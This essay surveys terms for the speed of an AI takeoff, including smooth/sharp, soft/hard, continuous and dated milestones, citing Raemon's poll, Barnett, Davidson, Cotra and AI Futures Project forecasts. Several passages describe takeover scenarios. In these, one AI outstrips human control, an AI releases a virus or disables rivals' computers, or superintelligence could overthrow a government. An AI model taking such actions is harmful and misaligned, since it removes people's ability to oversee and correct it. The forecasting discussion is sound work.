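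Neither word suggests a date, which is their main advantage over "slow" and "fast". But the two are hard to distinguish. Raemon wasn't sure how a sharp takeoff differed from a hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. One formula describes the whole curve, and it meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but anyone living through the eighth year would still call it sharp.

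In the same comment, Raemon doubted that the key disagreement was about smoothness. Another participant had suggested that the two sides differed over whether there would first be a "proto-AGI" nearly as good as AGI at everything that matters strategically. A smooth curve guarantees that such a system will exist at some point, but perhaps only for a few weeks. Raemon recommended the same pair of terms again in 2024, without repeating the doubt.

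### Soft, continuous, gradual

By 2024 Raemon leaned slightly towards "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history, and noted that people might mishear "sharp" as "short". Three years earlier, Raemon had got stuck choosing between the two pairs of terms and never finished the post.

The longer history of "hard" and "soft" takeoff is also a drawback, because writers have given the terms different meanings and added a "semihard" takeoff. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett traces "hard takeoff" to Yudkowsky, who meant that a single AI would quickly outstrip the world's ability to control it. "Soft" could then mean any other outcome. The pair is then at least as much about whether one system pulls ahead as about the shape of a curve. Tobias Baumann, whom Barnett also lists, uses "soft takeoff" to discuss how quickly autonomous AI's share of the world's economic activity rises.

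"Continuous" is more exact. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected from extrapolating past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that one advance achieves. Forecasters can measure this, but they still have to decide which period to extrapolate from. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so someone extrapolating from the 1700s would have missed the industrial revolution.

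Raemon would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" but expected people to drop them because they have too many syllables. The terms also don't specify how long a takeoff lasts. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that even a continuous takeoff would last less than a year, and 60% that it would last less than five.

Some of Barnett's readers preferred "gradual", because a mathematical function can be continuous without being gradual. The 2022 post on AGI difficulty also proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "gradual" and "sudden", and talking about takeoff "dynamics" instead of "speeds". "Gradual" is an ordinary word for what Christiano meant, but like "slow", it can suggest that people will have plenty of time.

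### A poll with thirteen options

Raemon hadn't won agreement on any one term before publishing *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, so Raemon put a poll in the comments. Readers could vote for or against each option and add their own. Raemon left out fast/slow by default, but it ended up among the options.

The thirteen options included smooth/sharp, soft/hard, continuous/discontinuous, steep/shallow, long/short and predictable/unpredictable. Somebody proposed "exponential" and "explosive" because words such as "smooth" might sound too positive. "Smooth/lumpy" conflicts with Hanson's existing use of "lumpy" for AI in which single systems outcompete collections of specialized services. Only "hare/tortoise" conveys Raemon's claim about dates, since the tortoise arrives first, but it would be a poor label for anyone who disputes that claim.

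When a reader asked for the options in order of popularity, Raemon replied that this wasn't easy to do. During the vote, one commenter said the favorites at that point were "smooth" or "gradual", contrasted with "sharp" or "abrupt". No final count seems to be available.

Another reader told Raemon that anyone who wants to change a vocabulary should settle on one replacement first. Raemon agreed, but said that worrying about this had kept the earlier post from being published at all. The reader had a point, because a term is useful only if other people recognize it, and a list of thirteen alternatives gives an author little reason to abandon the term everybody knows.

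### How long is the climb?

The most substantial objection in the thread came from a commenter who thought that what matters most is the time between the first AI capable of transforming the world and the first AI that is far better than humans in general. None of the words for the shape of takeoff named that interval.

The same commenter came up with a numerical example of a takeoff that is smooth and short but arrives late. In it, superintelligence takes a training run of 10^34 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), and the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33. Developers whose largest run grows about 3.3-fold every year will reach the two milestones a year apart. If they start at 10^26 FLOP, they need about fifteen years to reach superintelligence, and the takeoff takes up only the last year.

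Raemon at first doubted that the distinction mattered. Raemon sketched six possible worlds, with different mixtures of steady scaling and AI improving itself, and felt that the ones that looked smooth could just be called smooth. After more thought, Raemon allowed that the length of the climb might be a key variable, but suggested that people already captured it by combining "smooth takeoff" with "long timelines". The FLOP example responds to that suggestion. Raemon had already become less confident while writing the reply.

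The commenter was tempted by "long duration" and "short duration" but admitted they were clumsy. Raemon thought "long takeoff" and "short takeoff" would be just as clear. These are accurate names for Bostrom's original contrast, but another reader found them too close to long and short *timelines*, so they could bring back the confusion Raemon wanted to remove.

### Smooth for whom?

Another commenter objected that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" still sound like "slow". All three suggest that ordinary people will be able to follow events and keep some control, but a smooth takeoff could seem very abrupt to anyone outside an AI company.

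A commenter's recollection elsewhere in the thread supports this, since "continuous" evidently hadn't corrected the impression that "slow" gave. The commenter had met many people who dismissed Yudkowsky's scenario as science fiction and recommended Christiano's "continuous slow takeoff" as the sensible view. The commenter would point out that Christiano was describing something like the industrial revolution, only a hundred times faster, so if the original took 150 years, this one would take a year and a half. Someone suggested in reply that Christiano had expected more like five to ten years.

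The commenter who disliked "smooth" proposed "external" and "internal" instead. In an external takeoff, AI progress happens across the economy and the research world, while in an internal one it happens inside an AI system that is improving itself. Even an internal takeoff may proceed in small steps from the AI's point of view. Another reader had thought since 2012 that "soft takeoff" meant the external kind, and suggested "integrated" and "isolated".

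Raemon found these terms interesting but too committed to a particular mechanism, which might not turn out to be decisive. Raemon also thought it dangerous to try to control every political implication of a word, because people who disagree about the implications will see this as manipulation. Raemon wanted to drop "slow" and "fast" because they were actively misleading, and avoiding misleading words is a lower standard than finding words with exactly the right connotations. For the right connotations, Raemon would have chosen "rolling", but somebody had already said it was unintuitive, and Raemon had no good opposite for it.

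One commenter proposed "economic" and "atomic" takeoff to describe the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky more specifically. In an economic takeoff, AI causes very rapid growth before any AI could take over the world. In an atomic takeoff, an AI does something physically drastic, such as releasing a virus or disabling its rivals' computers, perhaps before the underlying abilities have had much effect on the economy. The commenter thought both men expected an atomic takeoff eventually and disagreed about whether an economic one would come first.

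This turns a vague contrast into a question that could be checked against events. But the proposer had to explain that "atomic" didn't necessarily mean tiny robots, and a reader who saw the word alone might well think of nuclear weapons.

The same commenter worried that people had started to associate "smooth" with the steady improvement of AI models. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, let developers predict some test scores, but not the score at which a model transforms the economy. Companies could also improve their models faster than people put them to use. The commenter wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 was already at "PhD level" in many fields but seemed likely to become obsolete before it replaced much human work.

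Davidson distinguishes a "capabilities takeoff", which concerns how quickly AI improves around the time of AGI, from an "impact takeoff", which concerns how quickly AI's effects grow in a particular area. The effects depend much more on deployment decisions and bottlenecks. Adding "capabilities" or "impact" at least specifies which curve "smooth" or "sudden" describes.

Another proposal was to describe a takeoff as *concentrated* in one AI, company or country or *distributed* across many, rather than by the shape of a curve. Its author found "smooth" and "soft" too abstract. People explaining why takeoff speed matters often end up talking about concentrated power anyway. The proposed terms draw attention to that risk but don't indicate speed, since a concentrated takeoff could last a week or ten years.

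### Eight ways to sort a takeoff

Barnett compiled his list in 2020 because he repeatedly found that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff meant something other than he had assumed. The entries differ in which questions they address, as well as in their answers.

| Term | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Hard or soft | Does one AI outstrip the world's ability to control it? |
| Slow, moderate or fast (Bostrom) | How much clock time separates human level from superintelligence? |
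| Slow or fast (Christiano) | Does output double in four years before it doubles in one? |
| Continuous | Does progress stay close to what past trends suggested? |
| No takeoff | Does economic growth stay below very high rates, perhaps 30% a year? |
| Individual or collective | Does one system take off, or do many? |
| Event horizon | Do present models of progress stop working at some point? |
| Accelerating change | Do capabilities follow smooth exponential curves? |

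A reader who tried to organize the list found four things that varied: the time span, the shape of the curve, how far the leaders shut out competitors, and the quantity being measured. People also disagree about how to measure time. Baumann suggests it could mean "economic time", adjusted for the rate of growth, or "political time", adjusted for the rate of social change. Others would prefer to measure how much AI safety work could be done during the takeoff.

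Someone in the 2024 thread made a related suggestion to measure AI's progress relative to human progress. If people can learn from AI systems and use them to keep up, a takeoff that would overwhelm today's world might be manageable when it comes. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether the takeoff will feel fast.

### Giving the number instead

Any pair of opposite terms divides takeoffs into just two groups. One commenter complained that this was far too little information, since some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years and others if it lasts more than six months. It is also unclear when a takeoff starts and ends. Some would count from when AI doubles the speed of AI research, others from when AI makes that research ten times as fast.

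The commenter proposed specifying a start, an end and a length. The start might be when senior government officials realize that AGI is approaching, and the end when AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to. Governments could take unprecedented action in that period, so its length matters for planning. Both endpoints are vague, as the commenter admitted, and they depend on who is in government as well as on what AI can do.

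A simpler version is to name the unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff" or "decades-long takeoff". Readers are unlikely to take "months-long" to mean "far in the future", and the phrase is barely longer than "slow takeoff". It still needs a defined start and end, and it doesn't specify the shape of the curve. One commenter defended the existing adjectives as a sliding scale, on which one takeoff can be slower or smoother than another, and thought a shorthand could do little more than that.

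The most detailed proposal used three numbers: the years until transformative AI, from then until fully human-level AGI, and from then until superintelligence. Its author's forecast in mid-2024 was 1.5/1/0.5, which puts superintelligence in mid-2027. A friend's was 4/2/0.1, with superintelligence about five weeks after AGI. Others the author had talked to seemed to expect something like 20/80/never. The friend's takeoff starts later and ends far more abruptly, and no single adjective would convey both. But the numbers are cumbersome, and few listeners would understand them without an explanation.

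The later commenter who hears "fast" as describing slope proposed a compromise in which a takeoff is *rapid* or *gradual* and its onset is *soon* or *late*. This gives timing its own word, so listeners don't have to infer it from speed. The commenter also liked "slow doubling before faster doubling", which summarizes Christiano's test, but recognized that widely used terms can't be much longer than a few syllables. Neither wording distinguishes a short takeoff from a sudden one.

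### What forecasters write now

Cotra's 2026 essay *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, keeps the old terms but puts "slow" in quotation marks. It also graphs technological progress under each view, so readers who misunderstand the word can still refer to the graph.

The essay also shows why writers can't simply swap new terms for the old ones. On Cotra's "fast" view, physical technology barely changes at first and then leaps ahead by centuries. Yet a footnote explains that the AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but *smoothly* from 2026 through 2029. "Sharp" would therefore describe the change in technology but not the change in the AI's abilities.

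Cotra draws both views with the same date for automated science, mid-2028, but notes in a footnote that somebody who expects a slower takeoff probably also expects that milestone to come later. Raemon holds the difficulty of AGI fixed, whereas Cotra describes beliefs that tend to go together. A listener who wrongly takes "slow" to mean "late" may therefore still often guess the speaker's timeline correctly.

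The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, still uses the word "takeoff". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts "AI timelines and takeoff speeds" by estimating when AI will reach a series of milestones, from full automation of coding to superintelligence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the coding milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

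The original scenario had AI going from that milestone to superintelligence over the course of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and calculated that if that pace continued, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Slower progress here makes the takeoff both later and longer, and giving its start and end dates conveys both without an adjective like "slow".

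Their group's forecasts had shortened a great deal by November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The update uses "Timelines/Takeoff" in a heading but "intelligence explosion" in its title.

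The older phrase "intelligence explosion" has become common again. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Christiano now talks in similar terms. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

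"Intelligence explosion" avoids Raemon's problem, since it doesn't sound like a date, but it conveys little about length or smoothness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks forecasters to specify which event they mean, such as when AI takes over AI research, when some physical impact occurs, or when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He adds that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but that it is useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun.

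No prominent forecaster seems to have adopted "smooth" and "sharp" as standard terms. Forecasters probably moved to dated milestones more because their timelines became short and specific than because of Raemon's post. Someone who expects several milestones within two years will naturally name the months.

Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, would stop using the vocabulary of takeoff speeds altogether. He calls Christiano's doubling test arbitrary and thinks "slow takeoff" lets people bring in unstated assumptions, such as that the public will be alert to the danger or that AI will be easier to make safe. He prefers to estimate the gaps between milestones, including the automation of coding, AI research and nearly the whole economy, and a thousandfold increase in the world's energy output.

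One respondent agreed that "fast" and "slow" were bad names but defended the spectrum from continuous to discontinuous, adding "smooth/sharp" in brackets. The respondent thought this spectrum had been central to disagreements about AI safety for about ten years, and that comparing predicted dates for milestones would replace an argument about how AI works with shallow forecasting. The warning is fair, because two people can give the same date for superintelligence while one expects a steady climb and the other a sudden breakthrough, and they would prepare for it differently.

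Outside these specialist discussions, the everyday meanings of "slow" and "fast" persist. The AI Futures Project writes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the public sees the group as the "AI will be fast" people and its opponents, who regard AI as a normal technology, as the "AI will be slow" people. The group considers this nearly right. It expects self-improving AI within two to ten years and a profound jump in capabilities afterwards, so "fast" here covers both early arrival and rapid takeoff.
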